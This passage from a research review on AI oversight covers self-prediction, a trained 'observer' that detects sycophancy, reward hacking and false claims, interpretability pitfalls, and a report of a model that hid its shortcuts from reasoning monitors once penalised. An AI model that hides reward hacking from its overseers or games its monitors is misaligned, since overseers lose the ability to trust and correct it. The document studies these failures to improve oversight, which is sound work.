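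An overseer has little use for these predictions, since it can run the prompt to get the answer. The advantage disappeared on a question closer to oversight, whether a model would change its answer under pressure from a user. But Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a large advantage on a similar question. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained two models to predict how Qwen3-8B would answer without it. They also trained the models to predict what Qwen would output after they replaced one of its activations.

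| Source | Target | What the models predicted | Target's own accuracy | Other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Properties of short responses | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | GPT-4o | Properties of short responses | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Binder and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Whether it gives in to a user | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
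| Li, Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Its answer without the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Its output after the intervention | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |

A model might predict itself well only because no other model resembles it so closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this possibility with 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They measured which of two sentences a model gave the higher probability, then asked it which was better English. If a model could consult its own internal knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, such as one with the same design but different random starting weights. After accounting for how similar each pair of models was, they found no additional match between a model's answers and its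 own probabilities.

They had not trained the models to predict themselves, so this does not refute Binder and colleagues. But it shows that a fair comparison needs two very similar models, which GPT-4o and Llama are not. Li, Guo and colleagues included a closely related model in another experiment, where models learned to describe what activates features inside Llama-3.1-8B. The older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself (76.2). Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best. Similar activations therefore seem to matter more than being the same model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the earlier studies similarly, arguing that a model can use its own learned abstractions to predict itself, but that this does not show it is explicitly aware of its own processing.

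Later results conflict on whether models have an advantage in explaining or predicting their own behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behavior were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But Barez and colleagues cite a finding that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, than at predicting another model's.

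Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to predict how often an edit to a prompt would change their answers. Qwen could predict this for Llama better than Llama could, though another pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction. Two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted that adding a misleading sentence to a math problem would not change their answers, but it changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini.

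A good record of a model's past behavior may be more useful for predicting what it will do than the model's self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received measurements of their own past behavior and predicted what they would do in new situations. Their predictions correlated with their actual behavior at only 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions, made from the same records, correlated at 0.28.

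*Introspective Coupling* tests whether a trained model reports its own behavior or recites what it learned in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on correct statements about how removing a hint would change its answers, while a penalty discouraged changes in its behavior. Its behavior still changed somewhat, making some of the statements outdated. When the old and new behavior differed, the model's predictions matched the new behavior 79% of the time.

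The researchers also copied activations from one question into another and measured the effect on both the model's answer and its prediction about that answer. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for a model trained without the penalty. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the predictions depend on the states that produce the behavior. But it doesn't show that the model monitors itself, because an activation that carries the content of the question could affect both the answer and the prediction.

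### Training an observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) uses self-prediction for oversight. Conversations with a language model normally have roles for the user and the assistant. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B another role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The assistant never receives these questions or answers, so they can't influence what it does next. An overseer can ask the observer to predict a response or to assess one the assistant has already given.

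Separating the observer's role from the assistant's lets developers reward the observer only for accuracy, while the assistant's training also rewards things like pleasing users. When the researchers gave the assistant equivalent training, it was a slightly worse overseer than the observer.

The first of two training stages used about 50,000 question-answer pairs. For half of them, the researchers sampled five responses to a prompt and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write questions whose answers held for at least four of the five. The observer had to answer from the prompt alone. For the other half, they secretly instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as speaking like a pirate, and the observer had to answer questions about the response without knowing the instruction. In about 15% of these hidden-trait examples, the answer labeled correct quoted a different response from the one the observer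 had received.

In the second stage, the observer learns by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. One task is to estimate how often a behavior would occur if someone edited the prompt in a stated way. The researchers check the estimate by running the edited prompt ten times, and the reward is

r = 1 − (p − y)²

where *p* is the observer's estimate and *y* is the measured rate, adjusted slightly because ten runs are a small sample. If the rate is 0.2, an estimate of 0.3 earns 0.99 and an estimate of 0.9 earns 0.51. The other task is multiple choice, with wrong options that describe how four other models responded to the same prompt. The observer therefore has to predict what this assistant would do, not just what a language model would probably do. In both stages, additional training keeps the assistant close to its original behavior.

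The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of behavior that it had not trained on. The table gives AUROCs for the observer and for two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, that learned from the first stage's data about Qwen. The Inkling-Small figures are ranges over three training runs, and the Nemotron figures are from the best run.

| Test | What the overseer has to detect | Items | Observer | Inkling-Small | Nemotron |
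|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A moral verdict that changed to match the user's opinion | 1,500 | 0.863 | 0.596–0.632 | 0.607 |
| Lies under pressure | An answer to a science question that changed because the user stated a harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 | 0.825–0.851 | 0.647 |
| Reward hacking | A step meant to cheat the tests in a coding task | 40 | 0.985 | 0.525–0.565 | 0.775 |
| False claims | A claim to be human or to have run code | 400 | 0.984 | 0.575–0.627 | 0.562 |
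| Value leakage | A numerical estimate that shifts when something unrelated, such as a donation, depends on it | 262 | 0.890 | 0.673–0.705 | 0.645 |

The observer's mean AUROC was 0.907. An external monitor, the much larger model GLM-5.3, reached 0.828 by reading the transcripts, and an activation oracle reached 0.796. Asking the assistant directly gave 0.776. The paper reports means of 0.684 for Inkling-Small and 0.647 for Nemotron. The Inkling-Small mean is higher than all of that model's detailed results, which range from 0.646 to 0.663, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

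Some of the tests are small, which makes close comparisons less reliable. The reward hacking test has only 20 cheating steps and 20 innocent ones, yet it counts for a fifth of the mean. One close comparison is with a version of Qwen trained for honesty, which reached 0.884 with a special prompt. That is only 0.023 behind the observer, and it did slightly better than the observer on sycophancy and on lies under pressure.

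The observer's mean AUROC fell to 0.823 when it reasoned aloud, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822 under the same conditions. Reinforcement learning had raised the observer's score with reasoning from 0.719. The researchers attribute the drop with reasoning mainly to the answer format. Without reasoning, they calculated the score from the exact probabilities the observer gave to each possible answer, whereas after reasoning it had to write a single percentage. But GLM-5.3's score barely fell under the same change of format, so either its reasoning made up for the loss or the format is not the whole explanation.

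The activation oracle was better than the observer at predicting responses in advance. On multiple-choice questions about what Qwen would say, the oracle was right 71% of the time, the observer 63%, and a model trained on the observer's data 43%. The oracle's training had included this kind of prediction. Predicting responses and detecting misbehavior are evidently different skills, even for tools that read the same model.

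Observer training unexpectedly made the assistant easier for other methods to oversee. Direct questioning improved most, from 0.776 to 0.892, and the activation oracle improved too. The researchers don't know whether the assistant's behavior became more transparent, its self-reports more accurate, or its activations easier to read.

### Introspection or modeling?

The researchers ask whether the observer introspects or merely models the assistant. All its training answers came from visible outputs, so it could have learned to predict the assistant as an outsider would. The other models trained on the same data scored low, and the researchers take this as evidence that access to the assistant's internal states helps.

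That evidence is weaker than the difference in means suggests. GLM-5.3 had an AUROC of 0.995 on the false claims from the text alone, so that test hardly requires access to internal states. Inkling-Small and Nemotron did little better than chance on it, so something other than the lack of that access must have held them back, perhaps how they adapted to the new role. And Inkling-Small did slightly better than the observer on lies under pressure, where hidden knowledge should be especially useful.

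Sharing weights could still help in two ways. When the observer reads a transcript, it computes nearly the same activations as the assistant did, with some difference because the main test used transcripts from before the observer's training. The observer also has the assistant's knowledge and habits, so it can work out how the assistant would respond to a different prompt.

The observer might detect many of the lies using only the knowledge and habits it shares with the assistant. In one test case, the assistant answers B to a chemistry question in 12 of 15 neutral trials, but usually answers A when the user says the information is for a weapon. The observer could answer the question itself, get B, and report a lie because the assistant's answer in the transcript is A. It would be right without any information about what happened inside the assistant when it wrote A. In the sycophancy and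 value-leakage tests, the observer has to judge how the assistant would respond to a different prompt, which it might work out by simulating the assistant.

To show that the observer reports internal states, someone would have to change a state while keeping the transcript the same, then check whether the observer's answer changes to match. The researchers suggest such experiments but have not run them.

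Training that gives the assistant a harmful goal could also affect the observer, because the two share weights. The researchers did not test the observer on models with hidden goals. They advise against using its reports to train the assistant, since this could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

### Predicting what an edit will change

Four of the researchers behind activation oracles developed a method that produced part of the observer's training data. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes.

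In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The names suggest the largest and smallest possible results, but the code uses them differently. The model gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged, it made this error in only 1 of 30.

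Predicting Gemma's response to the original prompt would have been a much easier test. Someone who had noticed that Gemma often misreads code like this could have predicted the error without knowing its cause. Predicting the effects of edits requires knowing which features of the prompt cause the error and which merely accompany it. The overseer in the invented example used a similar test, building cases that had either a good outcome or people's approval, but not both.

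The researchers automated the search for such cases with a program called CHIVE. It runs a model on many prompts, and an investigating model looks for unexpected behavior and tries 5 to 15 edits to find what causes it. An edit counts as changing the behavior if the behavior's frequency shifts by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it shifts by at most 15. The edits that make no difference are good distractors because the investigating model chose them as plausible causes.

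Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. In some conditions, Opus could also use one of three tools that read the target's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, for either target model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools.

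The tools' outputs usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behavior. The same kinds of tools had done well on models with planted secrets, where an auditor can look for a concept that doesn't appear in the prompt. In these ordinary cases, the cause was already in the prompt, so finding it among the active concepts revealed little.

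The researchers also reconsidered four of the published successes of natural language autoencoders, including the case of a model that replied in Russian because of faulty training data. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behavior alone. This makes the Russian case a less impressive discovery, although an auditor with several plausible guesses would still need a reason to investigate the right one.

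Training worked better than the tools. After training on CHIVE's results, two Qwen models became much better at predicting how edits would affect their own behavior, including on a new source of prompts. They roughly matched Opus, which had only the transcript. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's behavior as well as their own, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The improvement therefore seems to come from the data rather than from privileged information a model has about itself.

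These tests concern causes in the prompt. Knowing that the names "max" and "min" mislead Gemma doesn't reveal which of its internal states turn those names into a wrong answer. The researchers also barred the tools from intervening on the target, since that would come close to running the experiment whose result the tools were supposed to predict. An overseer who can edit the prompt doesn't need a prediction, but Karvonen and colleagues mean the test as a proxy for harder questions that no simple edit would settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested.

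### Small models that predict large ones

A predictor does not need to be good at the target's task. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained a language model with 760 million weights on each of ten datasets, then trained much smaller models in the same way. They tested whether the small models could predict which datasets would make the large one better or worse at a given task.

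The comparison used each model's loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct text. Across the ten datasets, the losses of a model with 57 million weights usually rose and fell with those of the large model, although training the smaller one took 1/175 as much computation. This was true even on two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and COPA, where small models chose the correct answer no more often than chance.

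This is possible because loss can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a small model gives the correct ending of a story a probability of 0.10 when trained on one dataset and 0.15 when trained on another. If it gives a wrong ending 0.30 both times, it chooses the wrong ending both times. But its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct ending, falls from about 2.3 to 1.9. If the large model also does better with the second dataset, the small model's loss correctly identifies the better dataset even though its answers are wrong with both.

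So a weak model can help predict a stronger one's performance. The weak model may not be able to solve the task at all, so its predictive success is no evidence that the two models solve it in the same way. The small models indicate how the large model's performance will respond to different training data, which is narrower than predicting its answer to a new prompt. On individual questions, the losses of small and large models moved together for most of HellaSwag but less reliably for SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. The smallest models, with 40 million weights, also poorly predicted the large model's average loss on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

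## What can be tested in an AI model that cannot be tested in a brain?

Several experiments that neuroscientists can't do on a brain are routine with an AI model. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call neural networks "completely closed and controlled systems". The usual obstacle to working out causes, that some of them are hidden, doesn't arise. An overseer who has a model's weights has at least five advantages:

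| What an overseer can do with a network | What limits a neuroscientist |
|---|---|
| Read every activation | Electrodes and scanners record a small sample of neurons, or averages over many |
| Set an internal state to an exact value | Drugs, electrical stimulation and surgery usually affect other tissue too |
| Repeat a run exactly | A neuron rarely responds the same way twice |
| Randomize the weights but keep the design | Nobody can scramble a brain's connections and leave everything else intact |
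| Plant a fault, so that the right answer is known | Experimenters can damage a brain region, but rarely know everything the damage changed |

So the part of the neuroscience dispute that comes from poor access to the brain does not carry over to AI models. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* gives an example. Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. The researchers suspected that this was because words with more letters tend to have more speech sounds. When they located the model's information about word length and disrupted it, the model could no longer predict the auditory cortex. This showed that the predictions depended on word length, which a prediction score alone could not have shown.

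The part of the dispute about what counts as good evidence still applies to AI models. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in their chip and remove each one, and standard methods still misled them. Han, Poggio and Cheung's prediction scores were sometimes higher for the wrong design, even on noiseless artificial networks. Full access helps little if a method produces an explanation even when there is nothing to explain.

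### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found voxels in the salmon that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

The analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If each voxel has a 5% chance of passing by chance alone, 1,000 voxels of pure noise will produce about 50 false positives. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each voxel would have to pass at 0.005% instead of 5%.

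*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged each layer's activations over each sentence and looked for patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Without a correction, several patterns passed the 5% threshold. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than guessing.

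Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss because it is not due to chance. Random layers scramble a word's representation without erasing it, so a probe can still detect words such as "terrible" and learn from its own training that they are negative.

The remedy is to compare the real network with null models instead of with guessing. The researchers fit the same probe to many randomized copies and calculate

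p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

where *B* is the number of randomized copies and *n* is how many of them score at least as well as the real network. If none of 100 copies does as well, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine do, it is 10/101, or about 0.10, which is not significant by the usual standard of 0.05. Even 20 copies are enough to reach that standard.

| What the probe reads | Network | Better than a simple baseline? | Better than randomized copies? |
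|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | BERT | Yes, at every layer | Not significantly, at any layer |
| Part of speech | BERT | Yes | Only at the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia, with 160 million weights | Yes | Yes, by the final layers |

Accuracy on the sentiment task is poor evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment, because accuracy is nearly as high with an untrained network. The result doesn't rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers.

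For the place names, the researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained token embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. Most of the "map" was therefore already in the embeddings. Randomizing the embeddings as well would have tested what the whole network had learned, not just the layers, so researchers need to say which null model they used.

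### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failures that people often lump together as fragility:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on luck or on arbitrary choices in the analysis | The salmon's voxels |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A linear rule for a network whose behavior is far from linear |
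| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two rules that agree on every test case |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The quantity measured is not what the claim is about | A probe can read a concept, so someone concludes that the network uses it |

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and null models can deal with much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem because more data of the same kind won't solve it.

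To make the problem precise, the paper treats every explanation as a surrogate model and asks researchers to state three choices: which questions the surrogate must answer, what forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. The error of an explanation *e* is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. For a linear probe, the questions ask for the label of each input, the permitted forms are weighted sums, and the error is the share of wrong labels. Once a researcher has made all three choices, which explanation has the lowest error is a matter of fact. Nothing in the framework stops someone from making choices that favor a preferred explanation. It only asks them to disclose those choices, so that readers can see what they assumed.

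The choice of questions can change which explanation wins. The paper describes a tiny network with one input, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals the input. The permitted explanations are circuits, meaning parts of the network that might produce the behavior, and testing a circuit means setting every unit outside it to 0. If the input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the error rates are:

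| Question | Neither unit | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the network output? | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| What does it output if someone sets A to 1? | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| What does it output if someone sets B to 1? | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

An overseer who asks only the first question has three perfect explanations, which are A alone, B alone, and both units together. Preferring the smallest rules out the third, but nothing about the network favors A alone over B alone. Asking all three questions leaves only the circuit with both units. An overseer who chose A alone and deleted A to stop the behavior would find that B still produced it.

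The example is easy because the units to test are obvious. A large network may have backup routes that operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them.

### Swapping states between runs

Setting a unit to 1 makes sense when it can only be 0 or 1, but in a language model an arbitrary value may be one the network never produces, and its effects may be misleading. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying a state from another run of the same network. Researchers use it to test whether an algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding state in the network.

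Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*:

1. Propose an algorithm. Here, the network might first add *x* and *y*, and then add *z*.
2. Propose a location in the network where it stores the intermediate sum, x + y.
3. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, which gives 6. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this the base input.
4. Run it on another input, called the source, such as 4, 5, 6, and save the activation at the proposed location.
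5. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the activation at that location with the saved one.
6. Compare the output with the algorithm's. Replacing the algorithm's intermediate sum with 4 + 5 gives 9 + 3, so the network should output 12.

An interchange intervention is a more demanding test than amnesic probing, which removes information and checks whether performance suffers. The intervention has to produce a particular new answer, as it did when replacing Texas with California led Claude to answer "Sacramento".

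Even so, a single success proves little. Each number in 4, 5, 6 is exactly three more than its counterpart in 1, 2, 3, so an output of 12 fits any location that stores two of the three numbers. The source 2, 4, 7 separates all the possibilities:

| What the copied state contributes | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 2, 4, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| *x* | 9 | 7 |
| *y* | 9 | 8 |
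| *z* | 9 | 10 |
| *x* and *y* | 12 | 9 |
| *x* and *z* | 12 | 11 |
| *y* and *z* | 12 | 12 |
| All three | 15 | 13 |

For this reason, Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely agree perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

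Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the test on the smallest version of GPT-2, which they had trained until it could add three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly. In each of its 12 layers, they looked for a set of directions that behaved like each possible intermediate result. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could swap only the total.

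The layers in between did not follow any one algorithm. Of the possible partial sums, x + y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use *x* but not *z* when it reaches *y*. But even this fitted only some of the swaps. The hypothesis that the copied state contained everything needed for the total was perfectly accurate at every layer. But it doesn't explain the order of the steps, because copying all the information that determines an answer copies the answer whatever that order is.

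Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network is in different computational states for different inputs. They therefore combine algorithms, applying each to the inputs it fits and leaving an input unexplained if no algorithm fits. They found a trade-off between how many inputs such a combination explains and how accurately it explains them. An overseer should ask for both figures, since a researcher can raise the accuracy by leaving out the difficult inputs.

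### Too many perfect explanations

The arithmetic network did not match any one algorithm perfectly, but small networks can also match too many. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logical steps can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is.

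The network had only six hidden units, so the researchers could search exhaustively for circuits that computed XOR correctly on their own. They found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical step, consistent with the activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit. In total, this gave more than 45,000 explanations of the network.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching the network for states that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

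The larger number somewhat overstates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different units. Also, running a circuit alone shows only that it could produce the behavior, not that the intact network relies on it. The 159 matches are more troubling because each passed the causal test that was supposed to identify the correct explanation.

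Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced both numbers, perhaps because it had less spare capacity, but the reduction stopped at about four functions. Another network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but think that anyone who relies on that possibility should show why it would happen.

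A network may spread an intermediate result across many units, so researchers usually convert an activation into new coordinates, swap some of them, and convert it back. They often restrict this conversion to a rotation or something similarly simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under assumptions that Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable.

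The main assumptions are that a layer's activation differs for every input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it. The conversion can then act as a lookup table. It can recover the input from the activation, compute whatever the algorithm would have computed, and produce an activation that leads to the required answer. The match is perfect, but only because the conversion itself carries out the algorithm. Flexible probes can mislead in the same way.

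Experiments showed that researchers can find such conversions. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm notes the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. With a flexible conversion, Pythia language models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps, even though an untrained model can't do the task. A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible conversion matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training.

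Linear conversions were more informative. Their accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance improved, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But they were sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear conversion may learn part of the task itself.

### Narrowing the choice

Random models like those in this experiment may also help solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends routine comparisons with several kinds of null model, many of which require no retraining. For example, researchers can randomize one part of a network or shuffle the labels.

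Another remedy is to test the explanation on inputs that differ from those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, their flexible conversions failed, which suggests that the conversions had overfit to particular names. An overseer could have discovered this without proving a theorem.

Researchers can also restrict which explanations they allow. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear conversions when researchers have reason to believe that the network represents the relevant information linearly. But some evidence suggests that networks represent certain concepts nonlinearly, so researchers who apply this restriction could miss a real mechanism. Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason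 to reject a completely different explanation.

They suggest that an explanation should also have to account for what it leaves out. A circuit would have to reproduce the behavior, and its supporters would have to show why the rest of the network doesn't matter. In the example with units A and B, this would rule out any explanation that cites only one of the units. If several explanations survive, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report all of them, not just the one their method happened to find.

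Some people doubt that a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and they don't need to choose between them. An overseer doesn't need to choose between the remaining explanations either if they predict the same results for everything the overseer might do. If they predict different results from deleting a unit, and the overseer plans to delete it, the choice matters and an experiment can settle it.

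Researchers can plant a fault in a model and test whether a method finds it. This complements tests on null models such as random networks, which show whether a method reports a mechanism where there is none. For example, Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide beliefs about a user, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one to exploit the biases of AI graders. Because both groups knew what they had planted, they could mark the tools' answers right or wrong. A good test would also include models that went through similar training without the fault, so that a tool could not score well by reporting the same fault in every model.

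A tool that can't find a planted fault probably shouldn't be trusted to find a similar natural one. Finding a planted fault is less conclusive, because it may be simpler or leave clearer traces than a fault that arises by accident. Verbalizers that could identify planted secrets did not help Claude Opus predict which edits would change a model's ordinary behavior. Barez and colleagues also think it is unclear whether current methods for studying mechanisms are good enough for the important failures that behavioral tests miss.

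### A target that training keeps changing

Overseers are worse off than neuroscientists in one respect, because developers may retrain or replace an AI model within months, while the visual cortex still works much as it did when researchers began studying it. An interchange intervention tests one set of weights, and the next version may store the same information elsewhere or use it differently. Even harmless updates have shifted the false-alarm rates of probes. Overseers therefore have to repeat their tests, including the null models and planted faults, whenever the target changes substantially.

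Training can also make a signal stop tracking a behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. A person or another model can often catch it by reading the reasoning, as long as the model being trained mentions it there.

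Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the words would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

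If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions fairly measure how many the model took, it took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned would have fallen slightly, from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run without visibility into the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Neuroscientists can rarely get this kind of evidence because they can't raise the same brain twice under different conditions. The main run was small, though, and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

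The incident involved written reasoning, not activations, but any signal that affects a model's reward carries the same risk. In an ordinary brain recording, researchers do not reward the animal for producing particular readings, so the recording puts no pressure on the brain to change them. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes direct pressure on the signal, but other training can still change it, as happened with Taufeeque and colleagues' probes.

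## Which oversight decisions can rest on prediction alone?

Researchers disagree about whether overseers can rely on tools that only predict a model's behavior or also need to know how the model produces it. The answer depends on the decision being made. A detector that relies on the wrong clue can still pick out transcripts worth reading, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

### The case for relying on prediction

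Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that explaining models through their neurons and circuits will probably fail. A large model's weights fill terabytes, but people can only work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would not need to be so large. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

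Hendrycks also points to the field's record. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, but the highlights hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units behind one task in a model with 70 billion weights, and those units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule.

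The argument about length is strong against a complete explanation of a model but weaker against an explanation of one behavior. The account of how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin fits in a sentence because it leaves out everything else Claude can do. Hendrycks's alternative goes beyond prediction, since it involves changing a model's internal states to control its behavior.

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* makes a more direct case for prediction. It calls the demand to understand mechanisms a double standard, because employers trust people in high-stakes jobs without scanning their brains, and doctors prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works. It proposes a Predictive Understanding Benchmark, which would judge every method by its forecasts in four increasingly difficult settings. The most important test would be whether a method also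 works on other models.

The benchmark uses proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best by giving the probabilities they really believe. One such rule is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

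In a pilot with Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model with about 2 billion weights, a linear probe scored 0.501 on unfamiliar data, while a predictor that used features of the model's behavior scored 0.104. The proposal describes 0.501 as chance, which is correct if the score adds up the errors for both possible outcomes, as Brier's original version did. By the formula above, always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the probe would be worse than chance. In either case its probabilities were useless, though it may still have ranked some cases correctly. The pilot covered only one model and two sets of factual questions, so it shows that a method's ranking can change with the setting, but not that behavioral methods are generally better.

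The comparison with lithium supports relying on prediction only when there are records of many similar cases. Doctors have records of many patients who took lithium, and new patients are much like the earlier ones. An overseer may have to judge a model that is a few months old in situations that nobody has recorded.

### The case that safety needs an explanation

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires knowing how a system's parts work together. Their main example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness. But researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to images of things and to text about them, which made the mistake easy to explain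 and to predict for other labels. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner could be disastrous, and nobody can test every possible image.

The example shows how an explanation can help people think of the right test, but not that it can replace the test. Someone still had to put a label on an object to confirm that CLIP would be fooled.

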